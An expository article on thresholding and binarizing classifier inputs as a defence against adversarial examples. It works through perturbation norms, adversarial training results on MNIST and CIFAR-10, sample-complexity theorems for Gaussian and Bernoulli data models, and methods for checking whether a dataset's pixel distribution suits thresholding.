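# Input thresholding and binarization as a defence against adversarial examples

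## Adversarial examples, thresholding and the data cost of robustness

Input thresholding is a preprocessing step that compares each number in a machine-learning classifier's input, such as the brightness of a pixel, with a fixed cut-off and passes on only, or mainly, the result. It is called binarization if every number becomes one of exactly two values. A change that moves no number across the cut-off then does not reach the classifier. Thresholding can therefore defend against adversarial examples, which are inputs slightly and deliberately altered so that a model misclassifies them.

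Adversarial examples predate today's neural networks. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025), the US standards institute, dates those against spam filters to 2004. In 2013 two research groups independently found that an attacker can produce adversarial examples by following a model's gradients, which measure how the model's error responds to each input value. The altered image usually looks unchanged to a person. Researchers have since proposed many defences, but stronger attacks have defeated many of them, so evaluators now normally assume a white-box attacker, who knows the whole system, including its thresholds.

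### Measuring a small change

Whether an attack counts as slight depends on a perturbation budget, written ε: the largest change the attacker may make, measured in a stated norm. A norm turns a list of changes into a single size. Take an image of only three pixels, on a scale where 0 is black and 1 is white, with the values (0, 0.9, 1). An attacker turns it into (0.3, 0.9, 0.6), so the changes are 0.3, 0 and −0.4. The three common norms give three different sizes:

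- ℓ∞, the largest change to any one pixel: 0.4
- ℓ2, the Euclidean length of the whole change: √(0.3² + 0² + 0.4²) = 0.5
- ℓ0, the number of pixels changed: 2

This attack exceeds an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, because it moves one pixel by 0.4, but it just fits within an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the attacker may change every pixel, but each only a little. An ℓ0 budget limits how many pixels the attacker may change but not by how much, so a single pixel may go from black to white.

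Most work on thresholding uses ℓ∞, where the perturbation budget has a natural upper limit. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) note in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that an attacker allowed to change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image uniform grey, which no classifier can recover from.

### What a cut-off does to one pixel

With a cut-off of 0.5, thresholding turns values of 0.5 or more into 1 and the rest into 0. If an attacker raises a black pixel from 0 to 0.3, which is a large change by the standards of the field, its output is still 0. But a grey pixel at 0.45 needs a change of only 0.05 to reach the cut-off, which switches its output from 0 to 1.

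Thresholding therefore erases a perturbation when the pixel lies further than ε from the cut-off, and can magnify it when the pixel lies closer, in this case from 0.05 to 1. The three-pixel image above is safe, since it comes out as (0, 1, 1) both before and after the attack. *Binarization as an Attack Surface in Weightless Neural Networks* (Coutinho, Vargas and colleagues, 2026) draws the same conclusion for classifiers that work entirely on binary inputs. Discreteness creates regions where attacks have no effect, but it gives no guarantee outside them, and how much of the data falls inside them depends on the dataset.

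### Digits and photographs

Most of the evidence comes from two collections of small images. MNIST, which LeCun, Cortes and Burges describe on its home page, *THE MNIST DATABASE*, contains 60,000 handwritten digits for training and 10,000 for testing. Each image is a grid of 28 by 28 grey values, or 784 pixels. The original scans had only two levels, ink and background. Rescaling the digits to a standard size and smoothing their edges introduced the greys. The files store background as 0 and ink as 255, which become 0 and 1 after division by 255. With 0 displayed as black, as usual, the digits are white strokes on a black background.

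Because of that history, very few pixels have values near the middle of the scale. Coutinho and colleagues found that 81% of the test pixels are exactly 0. With a single threshold at 0.5 and an ℓ∞ perturbation of at most 0.15, an attacker can change the thresholded value of only 2.9% of pixels, or about 23 of the 784 in an average image.

CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as airplanes, cats and trucks, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so an image has 3,072 values. These values are spread across the whole range from dark to bright rather than clustered at the two ends.

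### Robust accuracy and certified accuracy

Ordinary accuracy, often called clean accuracy, is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget. A single image has far too many permitted perturbations to try them all. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2018) state in *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks* that experiments cannot measure robust accuracy directly. Experimenters instead report accuracy under the attacks they ran.

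Because a weak attack can fail on inputs that are vulnerable to a stronger one, accuracy under attack is an upper bound on robust accuracy, as *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) sets out. The adversarially trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues scored 93.2% against an attack of 40 steps. The same network scored 89.3% when the attack had 100 steps and 20 restarts per image, and its true robust accuracy may be lower still.

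Certified accuracy is a lower bound on robust accuracy. It is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and for which a proof rules out any perturbation within the budget that would change the prediction. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of certifiable networks, requires both conditions because a proof shows only that the prediction is stable, and a stable prediction can be wrong. Suppose that out of 100 test images, an attack leaves 90 correctly classified and 70 are certified. Robust accuracy then lies somewhere from 70% to 90%, because the other 20 images withstood this attack but might not withstand another. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) notes that accuracy under attack can never fall below certified accuracy, so a reported result that did would point to a mistake.

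### Adversarial training and its price

The standard way to make a network robust is adversarial training: the developer trains it on perturbed inputs and recomputes them against the network throughout training. Mądry and colleagues write the goal as a minimum over a maximum,

min over θ of the average of [ max over permitted δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

Here x is an input, y its correct label, δ the perturbation and θ the network's parameters. The loss L measures how wrong the network's answer is. In the inner maximization, the attacker looks for the permitted perturbation that makes the loss largest, and in the outer minimization, the developer chooses parameters that keep this worst-case loss small.

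Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so developers approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which is also the standard attack for testing. In the ℓ∞ version each step computes

x(t+1) = Π[ x(t) + α · sign(∇L) ].

The gradient ∇L shows whether raising or lowering each pixel increases the loss. The attack moves every pixel by the step size α in the direction that increases the loss. The projection Π then brings any pixel that exceeds the budget back within it, and the process repeats. For MNIST, Mądry and colleagues used 40 steps of 0.01 from a random starting point, within a budget of 0.3. Each network update therefore required about 40 gradient computations just to prepare the training images.

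| Mądry and colleagues, 2017 | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ budget | 0.3 | 8/255, about 0.03 |
| Clean accuracy, ordinary training | 99.2% | 95.2% |
| Clean accuracy, adversarial training | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| Accuracy of the adversarially trained network under the strongest PGD attack | 89.3% | 45.8% |

Adversarial training worked well on MNIST, where the ordinary network's accuracy had dropped to 6.4% under a single-step gradient attack. On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained network lost about eight percentage points of clean accuracy and still misclassified more than half of the attacked images, although the allowed perturbation was only about a tenth as large as on MNIST.

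CIFAR-10 results have improved much since then, but robust models are still less accurate on clean images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the robust models on a public leaderboard with ordinary models of the same or a similar architecture. For CIFAR-10 at the same budget, the robust models trailed by 7.6 points of clean accuracy on average. The most robust of them reached 93.6% on clean images and 75.28% under a standard set of attacks.

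### The data cost

Robustness also requires more training examples. Sample complexity is the number of examples a learner needs to reach a given error, and it can differ sharply between ordinary error and error under attack. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) argued that this difference explains part of the difficulty of making photograph classifiers robust. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network had enough capacity to fit the training set fully even under attack, but it classified only 47% of attacked test images correctly, about 50 points less than on attacked training images.

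Schmidt and colleagues trained networks on increasingly large subsets of SVHN, a collection of house numbers with more than 600,000 training images. Clean accuracy levelled off well before accuracy under attack did. Experiments of this kind cannot show that more data is the only remedy, since another architecture or training method might use the same images better. Thresholding is one such change. When Schmidt and colleagues fixed a threshold layer at the front of their MNIST network, it needed significantly fewer training images to reach good accuracy under attack. In the Bernoulli model, a simplified theoretical setting with two-valued inputs, robustness requires no extra data once inputs are thresholded.

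### In what sense thresholding is cheap

Thresholding a digit image takes 784 comparisons, which is negligible next to the computation in the network that follows. A developer can add this step in front of an existing model and, where this works, skip the repeated gradient steps of adversarial training and avoid most of the extra training data. Thresholding also loses very little clean accuracy on digits. When Coutinho and colleagues varied the number of cut-offs per pixel from one to six in a memory-based classifier, its clean accuracy stayed between 94.5% and 95.0%.

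The reduced need for adversarial training is the least certain of these benefits. Schmidt and colleagues report that a threshold layer alone, with ordinary training, gave nearly the best robustness then known on MNIST at a perturbation budget of 0.1. Mądry and colleagues found that adversarial training had itself produced thresholds in their robust MNIST networks. Only 3 of the 32 filters in the first layer were in use, and each did little more than compare single pixels with a cut-off. When they built this and other learned features in by hand and left out adversarial training, PGD fooled the resulting models on every test image. Both teams' filters passed on how far a pixel exceeded the cut-off, so they did not fully binarize the input. Even so, the failure shows that a layer with a threshold does not always protect a network.

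### Binary inputs are not binary weights

Input thresholding is easily confused with binary neural networks because the two are described in similar terms. A binary neural network restricts its weights, the numbers by which it multiplies its inputs, to two values such as −1 and +1, mainly to save memory and energy. This restriction does not by itself stop a small perturbation. If a unit adds up 784 grey pixels with weights of −1 and +1, an attacker who changes each pixel by 0.1 can shift the sum by as much as 78.4.

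Binarizing a network's inputs and binarizing its weights are independent choices. *BEP* (2025), which presents a training method for binary networks, varies how the inputs are binarized. On time series, several cut-offs per value gave clearly better accuracy than a single cut-off at the median, while for images the median was enough. A network with ordinary weights can also receive binarized inputs, as can the classifiers of Coutinho and colleagues, which have no weights and store binary patterns in lookup tables.

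### The puzzle

Schmidt and colleagues found that adding thresholding to a CIFAR-10 network made no significant difference, even though the attacker's budget is smaller than on MNIST. An attacker on CIFAR-10 can usually change each value by at most 8/255, which is enough to push only values between about 0.47 and 0.53 across a threshold of 0.5. Defences that keep more than two levels, such as bit-depth reduction and thermometer encoding, also did well on MNIST, but on photographs they failed against attacks designed to get round gradient masking, the false appearance of robustness that arises when an attack can find no useful gradient. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference between the datasets to the way pixel values cluster. The practical question is how to tell in advance whether thresholding will help on a given dataset.

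## What theory promises when the data are binary

Schmidt and colleagues trace the difference between digits and photographs to the values a pixel can take, and they make the argument precise with two artificial data models. Each model has two classes, and a learner can reach good ordinary accuracy from a single training example. In the Gaussian model, where a value can fall anywhere, any learner needs many more examples to become robust. In the Bernoulli model, where every value is −1 or +1, a learner that uses thresholding doesn't need those extra examples.

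Below, d is the number of coordinates in an input (these correspond to pixels), n is the number of training examples, and y is the correct label, +1 or −1 with equal probability. The values −1 and +1 are twice as far apart as black and white on the 0-to-1 scale, so a budget of ε in these models corresponds to ε/2 for pixels.

### The Gaussian model

The two classes are centred at θ\* and −θ\*, and each example is its class centre plus independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every coordinate. θ\* has Euclidean length √d, where d is the number of coordinates, so a typical coordinate has a size of about 1. Because σ can grow in proportion to d^(1/4), the noise in high dimensions can be much larger than the signal in any single coordinate, and the class can then be identified reliably only by summing over many coordinates.

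A linear classifier computes such a sum. It multiplies each coordinate by a weight, adds up the results to get a score ⟨w, x⟩, and answers with the sign of the score. The simplest way to learn the weights is to take one labelled example and use yx, the example itself with its sign flipped if the label is −1. Schmidt and colleagues prove three results, in which c, c₁ and c₂ stand for fixed constants that may differ from one theorem to the next:

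- **Theorem 4, ordinary accuracy.** If σ ≤ c·d^(1/4), the one-example classifier has, with high probability, an error of at most 1%.
- **Theorem 5, enough examples for robustness.** If σ ≤ c₁·d^(1/4), a classifier whose weights are the average of yx over n examples has, with high probability, a robust error of at most 1% under ℓ∞ perturbations. One example is enough for ε up to ¼·d^(−1/4). From there up to ε = ¼, it needs n ≥ c₂ε²√d.
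- **Theorem 6, too few examples for robustness.** Let σ = c₁·d^(1/4), and draw the coordinates of θ\* at random from a standard normal distribution. If n ≤ c₂ε²√d / log d, every learning algorithm has an expected robust error of at least ½(1 − 1/d).

A classifier that always gives the same answer has a robust error of ½, so a learner below the limit in Theorem 6 gains almost nothing from its data.

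A rough calculation shows where ε²√d comes from. Averaging n examples leaves noise of about σ/√n in each weight. While this noise is larger than the signal in each weight, the absolute values of the weights add up to roughly dσ/√n. An attacker who moves every coordinate by ε in the harmful direction lowers the score by ε times that sum, and the signal contributes about d to the score. The prediction stays correct only if εσ/√n is below about 1. The learner therefore needs more than about ε²σ² examples, which is proportional to ε²√d when σ is proportional to d^(1/4).

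This calculation applies to one learner, but Theorem 6 covers all learners because its attack depends on the training examples and not on the classifier. The best estimate of θ\* from those examples is their average multiplied by n/(σ² + n). The attacker subtracts this estimate from inputs of the positive class and adds it to inputs of the negative class. The two classes then look identical to someone who knows only the training data. The attack stays within budget as long as no coordinate of the estimate exceeds ε, and every coordinate is small when there are few examples. The logarithm appears because the largest of d random coordinates is about √(2 log d) times the typical one.

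Theorem 6 describes how the need for data grows with dimension, but it doesn't reliably predict how much data a particular dataset requires. With the constants in the proof, σ = d^(1/4) and ε = ¼, the lower bound exceeds a single example only once d reaches about 3.8 million, whereas a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. Schmidt and colleagues also give two reasons the bound might not apply to real images. The images may have less noise, or a learner may have built-in knowledge of which class centres are plausible, whereas the theorem averages over random ones.

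Later work has found the same √d growth in other settings. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019) restates the result for harder problems, in which ordinary learning takes n₀ examples to bring the error down to one third. Robust learning takes on the order of n₀·ε²√(d/n₀) examples, again up to a logarithmic factor. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) studies models that learn from examples supplied with the query, without retraining. These models need only one such example to come close to the best ordinary error, but need a number proportional to √d to come close to the best robust error.

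### The Bernoulli model

In the binary model, which Schmidt and colleagues based on MNIST, each class has a template instead of a centre. One class's template is θ\*, a list of d values that are each −1 or +1, and the other's is −θ\*. Coordinate i of an example with label y = ±1 equals yθ\*ᵢ with probability ½ + τ and −yθ\*ᵢ with probability ½ − τ. The examples are pure noise at τ = 0 and exact copies of their class's template at τ = ½.

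- **Theorem 8, ordinary accuracy.** If τ ≥ c·d^(−1/4), the one-example classifier with weights yx has, with high probability, an error of at most 1%.
- **Theorem 9, robustness of linear classifiers.** Let τ = c₁·d^(−1/4), choose θ\* uniformly at random, and take ε < 3τ and any γ between 0 and ½. If n ≤ c₂ε²γ²d / log(d/γ), any algorithm that outputs a linear classifier has an expected robust error of at least ½ − γ.
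- **Theorem 10, robustness with a threshold.** If τ ≥ c·d^(−1/4), the one-example classifier applied to thresholded inputs has, with high probability, a robust error of at most 1% for every ε < 1.

The bound in Theorem 9 is comparable to the Gaussian bound, even though it has d where the Gaussian bound has √d. Linear classifiers can withstand only budgets ε of about the size of τ, which shrinks as d^(−1/4). For budgets of that size, ε²d is proportional to √d.

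### Why linear classifiers stay fragile

Suppose a linear classifier with weights w gets an input right, so that y⟨w, x⟩ is positive. The attacker may move each coordinate by at most ε, and the most harmful move in coordinate i lowers y⟨w, x⟩ by ε|wᵢ|. Because the ℓ∞ norm limits each coordinate separately, the attacker can make all these moves at once. The total loss is ε times the sum of the absolute weights, known as the ℓ1 norm and written ‖w‖₁. The classifier withstands every permitted attack on x exactly when

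y⟨w, x⟩ > ε‖w‖₁.

In the Bernoulli model, yxᵢ has an average of 2τθ\*ᵢ, so y⟨w, x⟩ has an average of 2τ⟨w, θ\*⟩, which is at most 2τ‖w‖₁. After the attack, the average is at most (2τ − ε)‖w‖₁. When ε exceeds 2τ, the average is negative for every choice of weights, including weights learned from unlimited data.

Schmidt and colleagues also bound the error itself, because an average below zero does not determine how many inputs fail. For the true class vector, which is the best linear rule, the robust error is at most 2·exp(−τ²d/2) when ε is below τ. When ε is above 3τ, it is at least 1 − 2·exp(−τ²d/2), and every other linear rule errs on at least one input in six.

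The one-sixth figure comes from splitting each coordinate's contribution to the score into two parts. The first part is 0 or |wᵢ|, with an average of 2τ|wᵢ|, and the second is a fair coin toss or nothing. The first parts add up to less than 3τ‖w‖₁ with probability at least one third, because a non-negative quantity reaches one and a half times its average at most two thirds of the time. Whatever the first parts are, the coin tosses add up to zero or less at least half the time. Both happen with probability at least one sixth, and the attacker then has enough budget to change the answer.

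### Why a threshold at zero restores robustness

The thresholding function T turns each coordinate into +1 if it is 0 or more and into −1 otherwise. A coordinate that starts at +1 stays positive after any change smaller than 1, and one that starts at −1 stays negative. So for every ε below 1 and every permitted perturbation δ,

T(x + δ) = x.

The classifier behind the threshold receives the same input it would have received without an attack. Its robust error therefore equals its ordinary error, and Theorem 10 follows directly from Theorem 8. This holds even if the attacker knows the threshold and the weights.

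The protection ends abruptly at ε = 1. The attacker can then raise any −1 to 0, which T maps to +1, and with ε slightly above 1 can flip every coordinate in either direction.

Thresholding cannot help in the Gaussian model, because Theorem 6 covers every learning algorithm, including those that threshold their inputs first. Gaussian values lie on both sides of any cut-off and arbitrarily close to it, so an adversarial perturbation can always push some of them across. Thresholding also discards how far each value lies from the cut-off, which is useful information.

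### A worked example

With d = 10,000 and τ = 0.1, each coordinate agrees with its class template 60% of the time. A learner trained on one example uses that example as its weights. On a new input, each coordinate adds +1 to the score if it matches the weight, after allowing for the labels, and −1 if it does not. The average contribution is (2τ)² = 0.04, so over 10,000 coordinates the score in favour of the correct class averages 400 (the mean margin), with a standard deviation of almost exactly 100. The classifier errs only if the score falls four standard deviations below its mean, which happens for about one in 30,000 inputs.

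All 10,000 weights are −1 or +1, so ‖w‖₁ is 10,000 and an attack with budget ε can reduce the margin by 10,000ε. At ε = 0.04 this reduction is 400, which equals the mean margin, and the classifier fails on half of all inputs.

Weights equal to the true class vector do better. Their mean margin is 2τd = 2,000 with a standard deviation of 98, but ‖w‖₁ is the same, so an attack with ε = 0.2 cancels that margin. The table gives the share of inputs misclassified under the best attack, calculated with the normal approximation.

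| ε | One example, linear | True class vector, linear | One example, after thresholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.003% | below 0.001% | 0.003% |
| 0.02 | 2.3% | below 0.001% | 0.003% |
| 0.04 | 50% | below 0.001% | 0.003% |
| 0.06 | 98% | below 0.001% | 0.003% |
| 0.19 | above 99.9% | 15% | 0.003% |
| 0.20 | above 99.9% | 50% | 0.003% |
| 0.21 | above 99.9% | 85% | 0.003% |
| 0.99 | above 99.9% | above 99.9% | 0.003% |

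With more training data, the linear classifier's errors move from those in the first column towards those in the second. The budget that cancels the mean margin is 0.04 when the learner uses one example, about 0.13 when it averages nine, about 0.17 with 25, and just under 0.2 with 100. More examples cannot raise it past 0.2, the budget for the true class vector. Thresholding raises the budget to 1 for both classifiers, which is 25 times the one-example value and five times the value for the true class vector.

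The general theorems are too loose to show this. The error bound behind Theorem 8, exp(−2τ⁴d), is 13.5% here, while the true figure is 0.003%. The constants behind Theorem 9 are so loose that at this size the theorem does not rule out success from a single example. Calculating the margins directly gives more accurate numbers for a particular d and τ.

### More data for a linear classifier

More data does not always reduce the harm that adversarial training does to performance on clean inputs. In *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, Chen, Min and colleagues (2020) compare an ordinary linear classifier with an adversarially trained (robust) one. They study how the gap between the two on clean test data changes with n. Their loss, −y⟨w, x⟩, rewards large margins rather than counting errors, and they limit the size of each weight. Their τ is twice that of Schmidt and colleagues, and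 the figures below use Schmidt and colleagues' scale.

In this setting, robust training treats each coordinate separately. Let u be the average of y times the coordinate over the training examples. A weight w on the coordinate adds wu to the objective being maximized in ordinary training, but only wu − ε|w| in robust training. If |u| < ε, the robust contribution is negative for every non-zero w, so robust training sets the weight to zero.

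As n grows, u settles at 2τ in absolute value. Chen, Min and colleagues prove that the gap behaves differently on the two sides of this value:

- If ε is at least 2τ, the gap tends to widen with every additional example and approaches a positive limit. More data only makes robust training surer that it should drop informative coordinates.
- If ε is below 2τ, the gap first widens and later shrinks to zero.

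These statements describe a trend, and the gap oscillates around it by an amount that shrinks as 1/√n. By their formula, for τ = 0.1, the trend rises until at least 36 examples at ε = 0.04 and until about 144 at ε = 0.19. From ε = 0.2, the budget at which the true class vector loses its mean margin, the trend never starts to fall.

All of this applies to linear classifiers on raw inputs. When ε is below 1, thresholding makes the perturbed training inputs identical to the clean ones. Robust training and ordinary training then solve the same problem, so the gap is zero for every n.

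### Testing the assumptions

In the Bernoulli model, every coordinate is exactly −1 or +1, so the inputs are the corners of a cube. If each coordinate may instead lie up to r away from its corner value, it can be as close to the cut-off as 1 − r, so the guarantee holds only for ε below 1 − r.

For pixels between 0 and 1, the cut-off is 0.5 and all distances halve. Perfectly black-and-white images are safe for ε below 0.5. If some greys lie up to 0.1 from black or white, the limit falls to 0.4. No defence could do much better than 0.5, because at that size an attacker can turn every image uniform grey, as Mądry and colleagues noted. On this scale, the limits for the linear classifiers in the worked example are 0.02 for the one trained on a single example and 0.1 for the one that uses the true class vector.

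A few grey values near the cut-off break the guarantee, but the model may still classify correctly. Each coordinate that the attacker flips changes the score by 2. In the worked example, 52% of coordinates favour the correct class under the one-example weights, and only flipping those helps the attacker. If a random 3.8% of all coordinates were close enough to the cut-off to flip, the attacker could cancel the mean margin of 400. With the true class vector as the weights, this would take about 17%. The share of flippable coordinates a model can tolerate therefore depends on how widely its evidence is spread and how good its weights are.

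The theorem assumes that the learner already knows the right cut-off. A cut-off protects a two-valued coordinate against changes up to the cut-off's distance from the nearer value, so the best cut-off is halfway between the two values. If an image's ink has the value 0.6 and its background 0.2, a cut-off of 0.4 protects both against changes of up to 0.2, while a cut-off of 0.5 protects the ink only up to 0.1. If the two values are unknown and differ between coordinates, the learner cannot learn from a single training example without further knowledge, because the example shows only one of the two values at each coordinate.

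The proof assumes an ℓ∞ bound, which limits how far each coordinate can move. An ℓ0 attacker has no such limit and can turn a −1 into a +1, and thresholding does not undo the flip. In the worked example, flipping 200 well-chosen coordinates (2% of the total) cancels the one-example classifier's mean margin, with or without a threshold.

The threshold still helps under the ℓ2 norm, though less. Without it, the attacker moves every coordinate by 0.04, a perturbation of Euclidean length 4. With it, the attacker must move 200 coordinates by slightly more than 1 each, a perturbation of length about √200, or 14.

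For ℓ0 attacks, theory supports a different non-linear step. *Robust Classification Under ℓ0 Attack for the Gaussian Mixture Model* (2021) presents a classifier that selects reliable coordinates and then removes extreme terms from the sum before classifying. When the noise is independent between coordinates, no classifier does better in the limit of high dimension. *Binary Classification Under ℓ0 Attacks for General Noise Distribution* (2022) extends the method to many other kinds of noise by discarding a few of the largest and smallest terms, and proves a matching lower bound on the error.

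When the inputs are bits and the attacker may flip some of them, robust learning can again require extra data. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) studies rules on inputs of N bits. It proves that, in one case, a number of examples that grows only polynomially is enough against an attacker who flips up to log N bits. The learner does this by aiming for a much lower ordinary error than it would otherwise need. The paper defines a rule class's robustness threshold as the number of bit flips beyond which no learner can succeed with polynomially many examples.

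### When a non-linear first step closes the gap

Thresholding turns a robust learning problem into an ordinary one on binary inputs. This helps only if the binary problem is easy to learn. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (Prach and Lampert, 2024) gives an example where it is not. All coordinates but one are random values of −1 or +1, and the label is an arbitrary function of them. The last coordinate is tiny, and its sign determines the label.

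An ordinary learner can classify every example correctly from the last coordinate alone. An attacker can set that coordinate to zero, so a robust learner has to learn the arbitrary function of the other coordinates. A perfectly robust classifier exists, since taking the signs of those coordinates undoes every perturbation smaller than 1. But Prach and Lampert choose the dimension so that the cube has at least 64 times as many corners as there are training examples. The learner has therefore almost never seen the corner it must classify, and its robust accuracy averages less than 51%. In the Bernoulli model, by contrast, thousands of coordinates each provide a little evidence about the label, and one training example provides enough of it.

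Extra distance between the classes can also close the gap between robust and ordinary error. Bhattacharjee, Jha and Chaudhuri (2020), in *Sample Complexity of Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data*, study classes that a linear rule can separate even under attack. If the classes are only just far enough apart for the attacker's budget, there are distributions on which every learner's robust error is at least of order d/n, while ordinary error falls as 1/n. The robust learner has to locate one exact boundary, which requires examples close to it. If the classes are further apart than the budget requires, an adversarially trained linear rule also reaches a robust error of order 1/n, which depends on d only through the ratio of the data's diameter to the extra distance.

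Bhattacharjee and colleagues extend the upper bound to kernel classifiers, which apply a fixed non-linear map and then a linear rule. For these classifiers, the bound depends on the spare distance between the classes after the map. Thresholding is an extreme case of such a map. When ε is below 1, it sends every perturbed version of an example to the same point, so all the distance between the classes is spare.

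Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, prove that robust learning needs no more examples than ordinary learning, up to a constant factor, for any set of permitted perturbations. This seems at first to rule out any gap between the two. Their learner trains many robust classifiers, each on a random half of the data, and combines their predictions by vote.

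The theorem compares worst cases over all data distributions. For linear classifiers in d dimensions, the worst case requires a number of examples proportional to d even without an attacker. Schmidt and colleagues consider particular distributions on which ordinary learning needs exceptionally few examples, and the number needed for robust learning, ε²√d, is still below d. The theorem also measures success against the best rule in a chosen class. In the Bernoulli model with ε above 3τ, even the best linear rule fails on at least one input in six, so matching it is of little use. Adding a threshold changes which rules are in the class, which more data cannot do.

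Training may still fail to find a robust rule that the network could represent. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (2023) studies data with many well-separated clusters, several in each class. Some small two-layer networks classify such data with nearly the best possible robustness, but gradient-based training converges to fragile ones. In *Feature Averaging* (2024), the robust network has one unit for each cluster, which responds only if the input's match with the cluster centre exceeds a cut-off of d/2. Gradient descent instead learns the average direction of the clusters in each class, which produces a network that is less robust by a factor of about √k, where k is the number of clusters.

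Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, change the non-linear step by raising each unit's response to a power, which suppresses weak matches much as a soft threshold would. For k clusters with centres of length 1, this increases the ℓ2 perturbation needed to break the classifier from about 1/√k to about 0.71, regardless of k. They prove this for classifiers constructed by hand. They conjecture that training arrives at these classifiers, and support this with a partial analysis and experiments.

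## Checking whether a dataset can be thresholded

The guarantee for two-valued data, such as those of the Bernoulli model, holds only if every value lies further from the cut-off than the attacker can move it. A developer can check how closely a real dataset meets this condition before building a defence. The quickest check is to plot a histogram of the pixel values. The developer can then count the values within ε of the proposed cut-off and test whether the values form well-separated clusters. The slowest check is to train a classifier on discretized images and measure how much accuracy it retains.

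### The histogram

A dataset suits a single cut-off if its values gather in two groups with few in between. Eykholt, Gupta and colleagues (2019) found in *Robust Classification using Robust Feature Augmentation* that about 82% of MNIST pixels are near 0 and 8% are near 1, with the remaining tenth spread fairly evenly from 0.1 to 0.9. The histogram that Chen and colleagues plotted has the same shape. Its logarithmic vertical axis makes the greys visible but also makes them look far more common than they are, so a linear version is worth plotting too. Histograms by Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019) in *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* show that CIFAR-10 values instead form a continuous spectrum.

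The histogram also helps in choosing the cut-off. Chen and colleagues give a hypothetical example of one-pixel images in which one class has values near 0.6 and the other near 1. Rounding to 0 or 1 turns both classes into 1, while a cut-off at 0.8 keeps them separate.

Separate histograms of red, green and blue don't show which values occur together, so Chen and colleagues plotted CIFAR-10 pixels as points in a cube with one axis per channel. For each of the roughly 4 million distinct colours in the training set, they counted the neighbours within 8/255 on every axis. The most crowded colour had about 1.57 million neighbours, while many others had only hundreds or a few thousand. The crowded colours lay along the diagonal of greys, and no visible gaps divided the cube into clusters.

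### Values within reach of the cut-off

An attacker can flip only the values that lie within ε of a cut-off. The threshold exposure is the share of such values, added up over all the cut-offs in an image, and computing it requires no model. For MNIST, it can be estimated roughly from the histogram. If a tenth of the pixels are spread evenly over a range of 0.8, slightly under 4% of all pixels should lie between 0.35 and 0.65, which is close to the 2.9% that Coutinho and colleagues counted at ε = 0.15.

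Whether a dataset can be thresholded depends on the number of cut-offs as well as the attacker's budget. At the same ε, Coutinho and colleagues found that an attacker could alter 6.1% of pixels with two evenly spaced cut-offs, 10.3% with four, and 100% with six. With six, the lowest cut-off was at 1/7, low enough for the attacker to push black background pixels past it.

A low share of values near the cut-off is necessary but not sufficient. If CIFAR-10 values were spread evenly from 0 to 1, only 6.3% of them would be within 8/255 of a cut-off at 0.5, which is about the share of MNIST pixels within 0.3. But thresholding would turn every mid-grey black or white, and many mid-greys in a photograph carry information.

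### Two demands on codewords

Thresholding at 0.5 is the simplest case of discretization, which replaces each pixel with the nearest of a few allowed values, called codewords. Chen and colleagues set two requirements for a good set of codewords. Separability means the codewords are far enough apart that an attacker can rarely push a pixel from one to another. Representativity means most pixels are close to some codeword, so replacing them loses little information. On MNIST, the codewords 0 and 1 satisfy both requirements.

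To see whether a pixel is safe, let v be its value and c\* its nearest codeword. An attacker can move v by ε away from c\* and towards another codeword c, which changes the difference between the two distances by at most 2ε. The pixel can therefore end up at c only if

|v − c| ≤ |v − c\*| + 2ε.

If no other codeword satisfies this, the pixel comes out the same under every permitted attack.

When values are spread out, adding codewords keeps the discretized image closer to the original but also adds boundaries for the attacker to cross. The table shows this trade-off for a single channel with evenly spread values, evenly spaced codewords and ε = 8/255.

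| Codewords | Largest rounding error | Values an attacker can move to another codeword |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 6% |
| 4 | 0.17 | 19% |
| 8 | 0.07 | 44% |
| 16 | 0.03 | 94% |
| 17 or more | 0.03 or less | 100% |

Clustered data avoid the conflict because few values lie near the boundaries. Chen and colleagues idealize each pixel as a true codeword plus noise, with the true codewords at least Γ apart. They allow noise of up to Γ/8, an error of up to Γ/16 in the codewords learned from data, and an attack of up to 5Γ/16. These add up to Γ/2, half the distance between codewords, so each pixel is still assigned to the right codeword. For black and white, Γ is 1, so the model covers attacks up to about 0.31. Many grey pixels in real MNIST images exceed the model's noise limit because they are more than 1/8 away from both black and white.

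Chen and colleagues return to one-pixel images for the opposite extreme. They divide the range from 0 to 1 into m equal intervals and assign the intervals alternately to two classes. Suppose m is 100 and the images are spread evenly. With 10 codewords, each covers about ten intervals, half from each class, and accuracy is no better than guessing. With 100 codewords, one per interval, clean accuracy is perfect, but a change of 0.01 always moves an image into an interval of the other class.

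No classifier could withstand the attack in this example, with or without codewords, because the true classes alternate. The example does not carry over directly to photographs, because a picture of a cat still shows a cat after a change of 8/255. Chen and colleagues use it to illustrate an ordinarily trained network, whose predictions can switch between classes over tiny distances. They therefore limit their conclusion to fragile networks, which discretization is unlikely to protect except on the simplest data. A network that is already robust can tolerate a few changed codewords.

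### Counting the reachable images

Chen and colleagues also measure how many discretized images an attacker can produce from one original. For each pixel, they count the codewords within the attacker's reach, including the pixel's own, and multiply these counts. With two codewords, a pixel contributes a factor of 2 if the attacker can flip it and 1 otherwise, so three flippable pixels give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible images.

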